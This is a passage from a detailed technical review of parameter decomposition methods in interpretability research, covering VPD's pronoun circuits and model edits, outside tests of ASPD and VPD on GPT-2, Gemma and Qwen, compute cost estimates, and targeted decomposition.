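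The previous-token pair therefore answers only part of the objection, because it shows that VPD can find a mechanism that is almost always active but not that it can separate two of them. The same query subcomponent also helps direct attention to earlier punctuation, with a key subcomponent active on 16 percent of tokens. The key subcomponents distinguish the two behaviors here, but two behaviors that were both always active would not have even that difference.

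### A circuit for choosing "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction by training new importances while keeping the subcomponents fixed. Using both random and adversarial masks, they were left with 150. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each one influenced the others.

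The two strongest routes to "her" were easy to follow. On one, the first MLP layer responds to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the next position. Removing the last subcomponent on this route from the original model changed its top prediction to "his". On the other route, MLP layers respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely.

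They repeated the search without random or adversarial masks, requiring only that the prediction survive when everything unimportant was removed at once. This left six subcomponents, which closely matched the two main routes and even worked for "The lady lost". These results don't establish that the six are the explanation.

| Probability of "her" | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
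| Only the important parts kept | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masks | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they can't stop other parts of the network from producing something else. A search with random masks alone kept 14 subcomponents and also failed under adversarial masks, so a test like SPD's would not have exposed the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same weakness affects much of the earlier research that identifies circuits by masking parts of a network.

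The larger circuit is also incomplete. Keeping only its important parts makes the model predict "her" with certainty, whereas the original model gives it a probability of 0.586, and an adversarial search can still push the probability below that. The researchers also haven't explained what most of the 150 subcomponents do. They estimate influence from gradients, which can be misleading when attention is saturated, as they were for APD. The estimates show where information flows for one prompt, but they can't be used to calculate the output without running the original model.

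In a matching test on "The prince lost", the search without adversarial masks again found six subcomponents, though some were also active in female contexts. Running the princess prompt with only these six produced "his". The model may therefore predict male pronouns unless something in the text indicates otherwise.

### Editing the model through its parts

If a subcomponent has a single function, changing it should change only the corresponding behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that were active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley, but rarely on the same characters elsewhere. They replaced the writing direction of one of these subcomponents with the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o". The edited model tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces.

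They compared the manual edit with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the edit on both measures. The researchers chose this task because a few subcomponents seemed to be dedicated to it, and they describe it as cherry-picked.

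The edit shows that someone can change a behavior by understanding one part of the model, without training on examples of the new behavior. But it is weak evidence that VPD gives better control than ordinary fine-tuning, because the LoRAs also benefited from the decomposition. The researchers used the chosen subcomponent to find the LoRAs' training examples.

A later experiment at Goodfire used the same model and decomposition to remove the model's ability to predict German. The researcher first let training rescale 16 subcomponents associated with German. According to their automatically generated labels, most of these responded to foreign languages in general, so the researcher kept only the one whose label mentioned German alone, which left a single number to train.

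With about four German tokens as training data, changing this number reduced the model's German predictions to chance and raised its cross-entropy on English by less than 0.1. The LoRAs needed 32 German tokens to do the same. Because the training required good performance only on English, the LoRAs usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian too. The edit to one subcomponent left French and Spanish almost unchanged but harmed Italian, probably because the subcomponent was less specific to German than its label suggested.

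This edit is better evidence for VPD than the emoticon edit because it spared languages that the training was not set up to protect. But counting only four German tokens is misleading, since the decomposition and labels already depended on much more German text. A reader asked whether a sparse autoencoder could have done as well. The researcher had not tested this and said a fair comparison would be difficult because an autoencoder's directions are not pieces of the model's weights.

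### Which parts belong together

VPD groups subcomponents on the assumption that parts of one mechanism are active together. Mayner tested this assumption against several alternatives in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*. He had predicted that a gradient-based method, which groups subcomponents by how small changes to them affect the output, would work better.

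The prediction failed in a test on 20 decompositions of toy networks. Grouping by joint activity scored 0.99 and the gradient measure scored −0.01, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the expected mechanisms and 0 is chance. These networks are an easy case for grouping by joint activity, because each mechanism handles one input feature and its parts are therefore almost certain to be active together. On a separate set of artificial decompositions in which joint activity carried no information about the right groups, grouping by joint activity scored at chance and the gradient measure reached 0.36.

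The language model has no known grouping to compare with, so Mayner tested how well it predicted text with only some of the groups switched on. With 1,024 groups, grouping by joint activity preserved the model's predictions better than two gradient-based methods. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", switching on only the selected joint-activity groups restored 99.9 percent of the lost log-probability of "her", while the groups from the other two methods restored almost none.

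This result supports grouping by joint activity. However, the pronoun test had only 16 prompts, and the gradient-based groups disturbed unrelated text less. The result also does not show that the groups are complete mechanisms. A planned test of how the groups interact gave no result because Mayner could not find the matched pairs it required.

### The claim that VPD was ready to scale

The announcement called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", which amounts to a prediction. Goodfire's summary was more cautious and said that larger models would probably require further changes to the technique. The paper also says that improvements will probably be needed and that some problems may only appear later.

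According to its instructions for using VPD on a new model, users usually have to adjust six settings. The weight of the importance loss and the learning rates for the decomposition and the adversarial search need the most attention. Larger models will probably need a larger importance network, and deeper ones may need more steps of adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories and found its parts and circuits cleaner than those of the four-layer model. That might be an early sign that results get worse with model size, but the stories are also much less varied than the Pile.

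The claim of readiness includes no model size or standard for the result. Researchers could test it usefully by applying the same five losses to a complete model ten times larger and reporting the same measurements: cross-entropy with only the important parts, the number of parts per position, and the KL divergence after 20 steps of adversarial search. Similar results after ordinary tuning would support the claim well. If the researchers had to replace one of the losses or settle for explaining fewer inputs, the claim would have been premature.

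Nobody has published that test. In July, Vigouroux and Sharkey took up another suggestion from the VPD paper, decomposing a model only for selected inputs. In September, Cao and colleagues provided the first outside evidence on larger models by trying VPD on the same three matrices they decomposed with their own method.

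## Tests on GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen

VPD did poorly in the first outside test on larger models. Cao and colleagues decomposed one weight matrix from each of three language models with VPD and with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). A judge found recognizable patterns in many of ASPD's parts in all three models, but did little better than guessing on VPD's parts in the two larger ones. Both results are hard to interpret, because the three matrices differ in more than model size and ASPD drops two requirements that earlier methods treated as essential.

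### How ASPD works

Cao and colleagues learn weight parts and activation features together and tie each part to one feature, because the weights alone can be decomposed in too many ways.

An ideal method would remove every feature and every part in turn, and favor decompositions in which each part affects or depends on only a few features. With 36,864 of each, that would mean testing about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. ASPD avoids this by using the same score to measure how strongly a feature is present and to determine whether the matching part is on.

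For a matrix W that turns activations x into y = Wx, the steps are:

1. An *encoder* reads the *residual stream* r, the running list of activations to which each layer adds its output, and gives every feature a score.
2. A batch top-k rule keeps the highest scores, an average of 32 per token, and sets the rest to zero.
3. A *decoder* rebuilds r from the remaining scores, as in a sparse autoencoder.
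4. Each feature c controls one rank-one part, u_c v_cᵀ, through a *gate* g_c. The gate is 1 if the feature's score is above zero and 0 otherwise.
5. The parts whose gates are on rebuild the output of W.

```
ŷ             =  sum over c of  g_c × (v_c · x) × u_c

L_local       =  squared distance between y and ŷ, divided by the variance of y
L_activation  =  squared error in rebuilding r, divided by the variance of r

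L_ASPD        =  L_local + L_activation
```

A small additional loss revives features that have stopped responding to anything.

The local loss measures errors at the matrix. VPD instead compares the model's final predictions, so its training signal must pass back through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues think this is a major reason VPD struggles in deep models.

A transcoder fits the same formulas if we remove the activation loss, let the encoder read x instead of r, and use the encoder's direction for each feature as v_c. That direction then determines both when a part is on and what it reads from the input, whereas ASPD learns the two separately. Cao and colleagues included such a transcoder in their tests.

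### Results on three matrices

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | MLP, into the neurons | MLP, out of the neurons | Attention, output |
| Layer | 1st of 12 | 14th of 26 | 18th of 36 |
| Number of parts | 24,576 | 36,864 | 36,864 |

Cao and colleagues trained each method on 2 billion tokens and then ran an intruder test, the odd-one-out test from the VPD paper. Ten times for each of 200 parts, they gave the judge, Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B, four snippets of text on which that part was active and one from a different part. Guessing would score 0.20.

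| Intruder score | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Assuming the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognize a part's pattern, it recognized the pattern in 46 to 60 percent of trials for ASPD. For VPD, it did so in 21 percent of trials on GPT-2 and close to zero percent on Gemma and Qwen.

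This test favors ASPD in one respect. The score depends only on when a part is active, and in ASPD an encoder much like a sparse autoencoder's determines that. A high score therefore shows that the features are readable, but reveals little about the weight parts attached to them. ASPD could score well even if u and v described the matrix poorly.

VPD's parts were also repetitive. For pairs of parts, Cao and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of tokens that activated each one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. VPD averaged 0.44 on Gemma and 0.18 on Qwen, while ASPD averaged 0.03 on both. A judge can hardly pick out an intruder that comes from a part responding to the same tokens.

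Two further tests do depend on the weight parts. For both, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each matrix. In the first, they found the output feature that each part affected most and had the judge rate, from 1 to 3, how similar the part and the feature were in meaning. They then subtracted the average rating for random pairs. ASPD scored 1.02 on GPT-2, 0.30 on Gemma and 0.61 on Qwen, while VPD scored 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17.

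In the second test, the researchers edited the weights. They chose an output feature, estimated which parts influenced it most, and subtracted between 1 and 50 of those parts from the original matrix. They then measured the chosen feature's share of the total change in all output features, and divided it by the feature's share when the same number of random parts were subtracted. A ratio of 1 means that choosing parts by their estimated influence was no better than choosing them at random.

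| Ratio to a random edit (share of change on the target) | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 (4.0%) | 2.7 (1.3%) | 6.7 (5.3%) |
| Transcoder | 3.0 (4.9%) | 4.3 (1.2%) | 2.5 (5.0%) |
| VPD | 0.9 (1.7%) | 0.5 (0.4%) | 0.9 (2.0%) |

When the researchers targeted several features at once on Qwen, ASPD's ratio rose to 11.1, while VPD's was 0.8.

The shares are less impressive than the ratios. On Qwen, ASPD and the transcoder put almost the same share of the change on the target, and ASPD's ratio is higher mainly because its random edits hit the target less often. Even with ASPD, only about 5 percent of the change fell on the target, though that is still a lot for one feature among 36,864.

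A more serious limitation is that the test covers only tokens where the target feature is active. ASPD uses gates during training, but the edited model has none, so subtracting a part from W can change the output on every token, including those where ASPD would have kept the part off.

The matrix W from the first section shows how this could go wrong. It gives (4, 4) on input a = (1, 1) and (2, −2) on input b = (1, −1). Suppose ASPD learns these two parts:

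```
        R1                        R2

     [ 4  0 ]                  [  2  0 ]
     [ 4  0 ]                  [ -2  0 ]

   on for a only             on for b only
```

With the gates in place, R1 gives (4, 4) on a and R2 gives (2, −2) on b, so the local loss is zero. But R1 and R2 do not add up to W. If we subtract R1 from W, the output on a becomes (0, 0), as intended, but the output on b changes from (2, −2) to (−2, −6). Subtracting P1, from the hand-made split in the first section, has the same effect on a and does not change the output on b. A test on a alone gives the same result for both edits.

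VPD trains its parts to avoid this kind of damage. The editing test therefore measures a useful property, on which VPD did badly, but not the one VPD was designed for.

### What could explain VPD's low scores

The type of matrix changed along with the size of the model, so these tests don't establish that VPD gets worse as models get larger, although that is the simplest explanation. GPT-2's matrix takes its input directly from the residual stream at the start of the model, where activations still mostly reflect the current word. The Gemma and Qwen matrices are in the middle of their models and take their input from inside a layer.

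That difference matters because, as Cao and colleagues report in their appendix, gates trained on activations from inside a layer can produce many parts that respond to only a few unrelated tokens. They give the transcoder's result on Gemma as an example. ASPD's encoder reads the residual stream to avoid this problem. VPD's importance network had to use the matrix's input, so on both larger models it had the kind of input that Cao and colleagues had learned to avoid. The input can't be the whole explanation, since the transcoder also read such an input on Qwen and scored 0.60.

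The length of the path to the output does not explain the pattern well either. The tested matrix is followed by 11 layers in GPT-2, 12 in Gemma and 18 in Qwen. VPD's score fell from 0.37 on GPT-2 to 0.20 on Gemma, although its training signal had to pass through almost the same number of layers in both.

Cao and colleagues also did little to adapt VPD's settings. They used the same importance-loss weight and the same two learning rates on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues advise retuning them each time. Both learning rates came from VPD's original run on a four-layer model, while the importance-loss weight was 0.00001, a twentieth of the original. A lower weight makes sense here, because removing parts of one matrix usually changes the output less than removing parts of 24 matrices, but how much less depends on the matrix. The researchers did adjust the weight of the ablation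 loss they added to their transcoder, from 0.0011 on Gemma to 1.4 on Qwen, but they kept the weight of VPD's ablation losses at 0.5 on all three models.

The number of parts was also unusual for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues used 3,072 subcomponents for each corresponding matrix in VPD's original test model. GPT-2's matrix has the same shape, but Cao and colleagues used eight times as many. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend staying within about a factor of two of the number the model needs. Their runs with up to four times the usual number went well, so eight times may also be harmless, but those runs don't establish that. VPD's original run was also longer, at about 13 billion tokens instead of 2 billion. ASPD was also trained on 2 billion tokens here, so it at least needed less training to produce readable parts.

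None of this suggests bad faith. Researchers usually know their own method better than a competing one. Cao and colleagues also published their settings and ran several checks in VPD's favor.

As a check, Cao and colleagues adjusted the weight of the importance loss during training until about 32 parts were active per token. VPD then scored 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen, slightly worse than before, so a badly chosen weight is a less likely explanation for VPD's results. However, 32 may be too many for VPD, which used only eight or nine subcomponents per matrix in its original test.

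Some other checks ignored low importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues had in their own intruder test. Others added ASPD's local loss to VPD and used the adjusted sparsity.

| Intruder score | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, ignoring importances up to 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VPD with local loss, ignoring importances up to 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
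| VPD with local loss, without ablation losses | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Ignoring low importances brought VPD level with the transcoder on GPT-2 but barely helped on the larger models, where the local loss alone also made little difference. Cao and colleagues report that the local loss made the parts more varied in all three models, but on Qwen the overlap between parts rose from 0.18 to 0.24.

Combining the two changes worked better than either alone on the larger models, Gemma and Qwen, but not on GPT-2. The combination raised VPD's score to 0.38 on Gemma, above the transcoder's 0.29, and to 0.34 on Qwen. Cao and colleagues still describe these parts as uninterpretable. The parts are much less readable than ASPD's, but their scores are clearly above chance, and fairly small changes produced them.

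The last row shows that dropping the ablation losses raised VPD's scores on Gemma and Qwen only slightly and lowered its score on GPT-2. These losses enforce the idea behind VPD, that parts should be removable in any combination. If that requirement were the main obstacle, dropping them should have helped a great deal. Much of the trouble may therefore have other causes, such as the importance network or VPD's learning rate, which was a sixth of ASPD's.

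Adding an ablation loss to the transcoder lowered its score on Qwen from 0.60 to 0.22, which points the other way. But this loss switched unused parts fully on or off at random, and the transcoder in this test had no loss to make its parts add up to the matrix. With tens of thousands of unused parts, the output can stay correct only if their contributions are small or nearly cancel. Cao and colleagues never tried the two losses together on the transcoder, although VPD relies on both.

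Testing a single matrix is also easier in some ways than testing a whole model, because errors cannot build up from layer to layer. But Qwen-3-8B has 252 attention and MLP matrices, and partly removing one of them may hardly affect the final prediction, which would give VPD's losses little training signal. In VPD's original run, the importance network also received the activations entering all 24 matrices. A result on one matrix, good or poor, therefore does not settle how VPD would do on a whole model.

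These results are good evidence that VPD does not transfer to larger models with roughly its published settings, but much weaker evidence that it cannot be made to work on them. Cao and colleagues made a serious attempt, completing the training and enlarging the importance network for the bigger models, but a method that can scale might well have failed their test. A better test would decompose the same type of matrix at the same relative depth in models of increasing size, and tune VPD for each model.

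VPD's developers have not publicly responded. The October 2026 version of their paper does not discuss ASPD, and by late that month nobody had mentioned the results in the comments on the forum post where Bushnaq and colleagues called the approach nearly ready to scale.

Other large runs provide little further evidence. *SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, May 2026) describes applying VPD to ten matrices of a 13-billion-parameter model. The run stopped after less than a quarter of its planned steps, used only 128 parts per matrix and included no test of whether the parts were interpretable.

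*Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* includes a matrix from Qwen3.5-27B, a model more than three times the size of Qwen-3-8B. Its method rewrites a matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, which is a different goal from VPD's. Still, the published figures show how easy a test on one matrix can be to pass. Replacing the matrix in Qwen3.5-27B changed the model's cross-entropy by less than 0.001. Replacing 48 matrices in GPT-2 small raised its cross-entropy by 0.15, though the two figures come from different evaluations.

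### All 72 matrices of GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues also used ASPD on every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. They split each of the 72 matrices into 6,144 parts, or 442,368 in total, and again kept an average of 32 active per matrix, which is about 2,300 per token across the model. VPD used 205 active parts per token on its four-layer model, which had a third as many matrices.

Within each layer, the query, key and value matrices share one set of gates, and the attention output and the two MLP matrices share another. Part 228 of an attention output matrix is therefore active on the same tokens as part 228 of both MLP matrices in that layer. The model has a third as many gates as parts, 147,456 in total.

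To trace a computation, the researchers looked for pairs in which one part writes along the direction that a later part reads, on tokens where the later part is active. They tested this on a well-known circuit. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary". In 2022, researchers had worked out which attention heads are responsible. Cao and colleagues looked inside those heads and found parts for each main step (layers count from 0):

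- In layer 3, a head attends from the second "John" to the first. One of its output parts responds to repeated names.
- In layer 4, a head attends from "went" to the first "John", and its output parts carry the information that the previous word was a name.
- In layer 5, a head attends from the second "John" to "went", the word that followed the first "John". Its query part responds to names and its key part to words that follow names.
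- In layer 8, a head combines the signals from layers 3 and 5. It attends from the final "to" to the second "John", and one of its output parts suppresses certain names.
- In layer 9, a head attends from "to" to "Mary". Its output parts make women's names more likely and men's names less likely.

Subtracting the query and key parts from the layer 5 head removed its attention pattern entirely, and a similar edit to a layer 8 head strongly weakened its pattern. The researchers also tested some of the parts on other text. For example, the layer 3 part for repeated names responded strongly when random tokens appeared a second time.

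This is a more detailed account of the circuit than a list of heads, and it came from a decomposition trained on ordinary text. But Cao and colleagues used the earlier map to decide which heads and words to examine, so they have not shown that ASPD can find an unknown circuit. They also studied only one prompt, and they measured how their edits changed attention, not whether the model still answered "Mary".

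They found no part specific to Mary. The parts in layer 9 could explain why the model favors a woman's name, but not why it outputs "Mary" rather than "Anne". If both names in the prompt belonged to women, this explanation would not predict an answer. The researchers also found several parts for "the word after a name", but none for "the word after John". They suggest that more parts per matrix might give finer distinctions, and that some of the near-duplicates could result from feature splitting. Parameter decomposition was supposed to avoid this dependence on the number of parts.

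The run does not show how well ASPD explains GPT-2 as a whole. During training, each matrix received the original model's activations, so errors in early layers never reached later ones. The paper does not report how well the model predicts text when all 72 matrices use only their active parts, the measurement needed to compare ASPD with VPD. An appendix gives the size of an importance network for running VPD on all of GPT-2 small, but the paper contains no results from such a run.

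### Whether ASPD's success counts for parameter decomposition

ASPD produces readable parts in a model with 8 billion parameters. Whether this is a success for parameter decomposition depends on how much of the original idea a revised method has to keep.

There is a good case that ASPD counts. It keeps the claim that researchers should look for mechanisms by splitting up the weights, and its parts are rank-one pieces that people can subtract from the original matrix. It changed the losses, but VPD's developers had written that they were not confident their choices were optimal, and they expected later methods to resemble VPD "in spirit" even if important parts needed rethinking. ASPD is also more than a renamed transcoder. Learning the reading direction separately and using the residual stream for the gates raised the intruder score on Gemma from 0.29 to 0.62, though on Qwen the two methods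 were about equal.

On this view, rejecting ASPD would mean judging the approach by one choice of losses, and researchers would then have to call the approach a failure whenever someone improved it.

The case against ASPD starts from two requirements it drops. Its parts do not have to add up to the model's weights, and the model does not have to work when unused parts are removed in other combinations. The first requirement helps detect invented parts. According to a comment under *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, if a method invents extra parts to make a linear map look sparser, the parts should no longer add up to the map. Extra parts can still cancel each other, so later methods also test removals. Without either safeguard, ASPD's losses do not prevent it from covering one multiplication with as many specialized parts as it has room for. Braun and colleagues had made the same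 complaint about transcoders.

Including transcoders is also awkward. They date from 2024, before the first parameter decomposition paper. If they count as parameter decomposition, then much of what the field had already achieved with activations counts as a success for the newer approach, and there is little reason left to ask whether parameter decomposition can scale.

On the question of scale, the case against counting ASPD's results as evidence for VPD is stronger. ASPD does not test VPD's central hypothesis, that unused parts can be removed in any combination, so its success cannot confirm that hypothesis. The results do support the narrower claim that rank-one parts tied to activation features can be readable and useful for some edits in matrices from models of this size. They also give some reason to think VPD's low scores are not due to a lack of structure in those matrices, although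 some of that structure may belong to the activations instead of the weights.

Researchers could narrow the gap without starting again by reporting how far ASPD's parts are from adding up to each matrix, measuring what an edit does on tokens where the target feature is absent, and checking whether doubling the number of parts splits the existing ones. Cao and colleagues still see value in the requirement they dropped. They think an ablation loss could make edits more reliable and would prevent feature splitting by design, but that adding one to ASPD would take substantial work. They are also unsure whether parts that meet the requirement can be obtained at all.

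## What it costs to decompose a larger model

Decomposing VPD's small test model probably took about four times as much computation as training it. If that ratio holds for larger models, the computation required might alone explain why nobody has published a decomposition of a complete model with billions of parameters. The missing result would then be weak evidence of whether the method works. By rough arithmetic, this explanation is plausible for models that large, but not for models three or ten times the size of VPD's.

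### Memory

VPD's test model has 28.3 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices, so 38,912 full-size components like APD's would contain about 1.1 trillion numbers, or 4.4 terabytes at four bytes each. Sharkey told Filan that the team had not aimed for efficiency with APD because it first wanted a theoretically satisfactory method.

Rank-one subcomponents need about 9,000 times less. A piece of a 768-by-768 attention matrix is two vectors with 1,536 numbers in total, and a piece of an MLP matrix has 3,840. Bushnaq and colleagues gave each of the four layers 3,072 attention subcomponents and 6,656 MLP subcomponents:

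```
4 × ( 3,072 × 1,536  +  6,656 × 3,840 )  ≈  121 million numbers
```

That is still four times as many numbers as the weights they describe. The importance network adds about 540 million more. Training also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for every number, which brings the total to about 11 gigabytes. Processing each batch of text takes additional memory, but a few graphics processors (GPUs) should be enough.

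### Computation

One APD update takes two forward and two backward passes, as Sharkey explained to Filan. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass computes the gradients. VPD uses less memory but more passes. At each step, it runs the original model once and the importance network forward and backward. It also runs the masked model forward and backward four times, once with random masks and three times for the adversarial search.

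Vigouroux and Sharkey give simple rules for estimating the cost. A forward pass takes about two operations per number for each token, and a backward pass takes twice as many as a forward pass. Applied to VPD's published dimensions, these rules give:

| Work per token | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 billion | 2% |
| Importance network | 3.3 billion | 45% |
| Masked model, random masks | 1.0 billion | 13% |
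| Masked model, adversarial masks | 2.9 billion | 40% |

VPD ran for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts of 512 tokens each, or 13 billion tokens in total. The run took about 10²⁰ operations, while training the original model on 52 billion tokens took about 2.2 × 10¹⁹.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not report their hardware or running time. A GPU sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40 percent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, would need about 67 hours for the final run, which would cost about $200 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Real software may be several times less efficient, and the researchers made many other runs while developing the method. Even so, the final run was expensive only compared with a very small model.

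### An estimate for a model with 8 billion parameters

Qwen-3-8B has 6.9 billion weights in its 252 attention and MLP matrices, about 245 times as many as VPD's test model. To estimate the cost of running VPD on all of them, assume that:

- the number of subcomponents per matrix grows in proportion to the model's width, which is 4,096 instead of 768;
- the importance network keeps its proportions, at 2.7 times the width and twice the depth of the model;
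- each step still includes four passes through the masked model.

| | VPD's test model | Qwen-3-8B (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents | 38,912 | 2.5 million |
| Numbers in the subcomponents | 121 million | 35 billion |
| Numbers in the importance network | 540 million | 144 billion |
| Memory for all of these during training | 11 gigabytes | 2.9 terabytes |
| Operations per token | 7.4 billion | 1.7 trillion |

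Memory and computation per token both grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A wider model has more subcomponents per matrix, and each one is longer, but their total size grows only about as fast as the matrix does.

The total cost also depends on how much text the run needs, which nobody has measured. The table shows the cost for three possible amounts, assuming the same GPU speed and rent as before.

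| Length of training | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as VPD's original run | 13 billion | 16,000 | $47,000 |
| In proportion to the number of subcomponents | 830 billion | 1 million | $3 million |
| In proportion to the number of weights | 3.2 trillion | 3.9 million | $12 million |

Decomposing a larger model might require longer training because the model has more mechanisms, including some that appear in few texts. But Cao and colleagues used 2 billion tokens for each of their three models, and ASPD found readable parts in all of them. This weakly suggests that training doesn't have to grow as fast as the model, although they decomposed single matrices and used a different method.

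Other choices could raise these figures. Using 36,864 parts for every matrix, as Cao and colleagues did for one, would roughly double them. If a deeper model needed 20 adversarial steps instead of 3, they would triple. VPD's settings need tuning for each new model, so a successful run might follow many unsuccessful ones.

An importance network half as deep as the model, the shallowest that Bushnaq and colleagues typically use, would cut the compute by about a quarter. ASPD's local loss also saves compute by not passing gradients through later layers, but it no longer tests the effect on the model's output.

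### Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

Targeted parameter decomposition (tPD) cuts the cost by explaining less of the model. Its users choose some *target* inputs, which can be anything from one prompt to a large body of text, and the method looks only for the parts that process them. Everything else stays together in a catch-all part for each matrix, Δ. It has the same formula as VPD's delta component, but VPD keeps that component small and tests removing it on every input. In tPD, Δ can be large and contain most of the model. Each training step works as follows:

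1. The method takes one batch of target inputs and one batch of ordinary text from the model's training data.
2. On the target batch, an adversarial search removes any amount of Δ and of the unimportant subcomponents. The important subcomponents therefore have to reproduce the output without help from Δ.
3. On the ordinary batch, Δ stays fully on, while random masks partly remove the unimportant subcomponents.
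4. The importance loss counts the subcomponents used on both batches but never counts Δ. A mechanism that only ordinary text uses is therefore cheapest to leave in Δ.

The matrix W from the first section shows why the ordinary text is necessary. Suppose a = (1, 1) is the only target input and b = (1, −1) stands for ordinary text. A method run only on a could return R1 from the ASPD example, which gives the whole output on a, but subtracting R1 from W damages the output on b. With b in the ordinary batch, tPD would have to count R1 as important on b or produce errors whenever a mask partly removes it. P1, from the split by hand, also gives the whole output on a but contributes nothing on b, so tPD should learn P1 and leave P2 in Δ.

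### Tests of targeted decomposition

Vigouroux and Sharkey first tested tPD on the 50-neuron toy network with 100 functions, choosing three of its inputs as targets. In the matrix that reads the inputs, tPD found exactly the three expected parts. It needed as few as 5 subcomponents per matrix, while a full decomposition needs at least 100, and it converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

They then used VPD's four-layer language model with two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model completes these with "np" and "pd", the usual Python abbreviations. They found 77 subcomponents. A second run from a different random start produced similar ones, especially in the directions they read from. They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately, and 69 of the 77 had a close match in at least one of those runs.

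The agreement between runs is more impressive than the small number of parts, for the same reason as in the GPT-2 test on two sentences. The two prompts contain only five different positions, so five rank-one pieces per matrix, or 120 in total, would be enough even for random weights.

A broader test used CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that this decomposition took about 7 percent as much computation as VPD's full run. It processed about 3.3 billion tokens, a quarter of VPD's total, and its importance network was about a tenth the size of VPD's.

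The method returned 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition. About 90 were active per token, and the KL divergence under adversarial masks averaged 0.45. Over all kinds of text, VPD averaged 205 active subcomponents and a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of search. But CSS is much more repetitive than general text, so lower numbers are expected.

The model still predicted CSS fairly well with only these 1,638 subcomponents. Its KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. In English, the reduced model tended to predict "the" over and over.

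Many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also used outside CSS, so removing them all would have damaged the model's other abilities. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead looked for subcomponents that were rarely active elsewhere. One helped predict units such as "px" after a number, and another responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such a subcomponent made the model's predictions worse on CSS but barely changed them on other languages.

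The largest test used the same two Python prompts in a twelve-layer model and found 248 subcomponents. Removing the ones specific to these prompts erased both completions, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. A second decomposition used the two prompts alone, without ordinary text or a catch-all part. It reproduced the outputs, but removing any of its parts badly disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated text.

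Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried to rewire the model by swapping the directions that a "numpy" subcomponent and a "pandas" subcomponent write to. They did this for two such pairs, both in one layer. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code, while most other predictions barely changed. This is good evidence that the subcomponents do what they seem to do, because training did not optimize for such swaps and the researchers tried no other pairs. They acknowledge that short memorized phrases are easier to edit than broader knowledge would be.

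### What a partial explanation leaves out

Targeted decomposition (tPD) may recover only part of a mechanism. In the toy model with an identity matrix in the middle, tPD with one input feature as the target recovered only the part of the matrix that this feature uses. With three features as targets, it recovered the whole matrix. Separate mechanisms can also merge if they are always active together on the chosen inputs. On the two Python prompts, tPD found 77 subcomponents, while 1,708 are active in VPD's full decomposition.

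Backup mechanisms are a more serious problem for anyone trying to remove knowledge from a model. If two mechanisms can each produce the same output, the importance loss favors keeping one and leaving the other in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network in which either of two attention layers could do a copying task on its own, and tPD missed many of the attention parts. Full decompositions may have this problem too.

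To look for hidden backups, the researchers checked whether removing a subcomponent did more damage when only the important parts were present than in the full model. They found no sign of missing backups for the Python prompts but some preliminary evidence of them for CSS. The check works for only a small fraction of subcomponents.

Researchers also have to choose the inputs. In 2025, Sharkey told Filan that interpretability should use as broad a range of inputs as possible, so that researchers can find structure before deciding what to ask about it. tPD keeps some of this approach, because its users do not have to specify what task the model is performing. But tPD would not reveal a dangerous mechanism that is inactive on every chosen input.

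Explaining the whole model one topic at a time might not save any compute. A topic the size of CSS takes 7 percent of the compute of VPD's full run, so about 14 of them would take as much as the full run, and researchers would still have to fit the separate results together.

### Sparse weight decomposition

Another method that needs less compute does not search for parts that only some inputs need. Sparse weight decomposition (SWD), described in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), approximates a matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one part that reads from and writes to only a few activations. An iterative solver fits A and B to W's outputs on a small amount of text, so there is no importance network to train.

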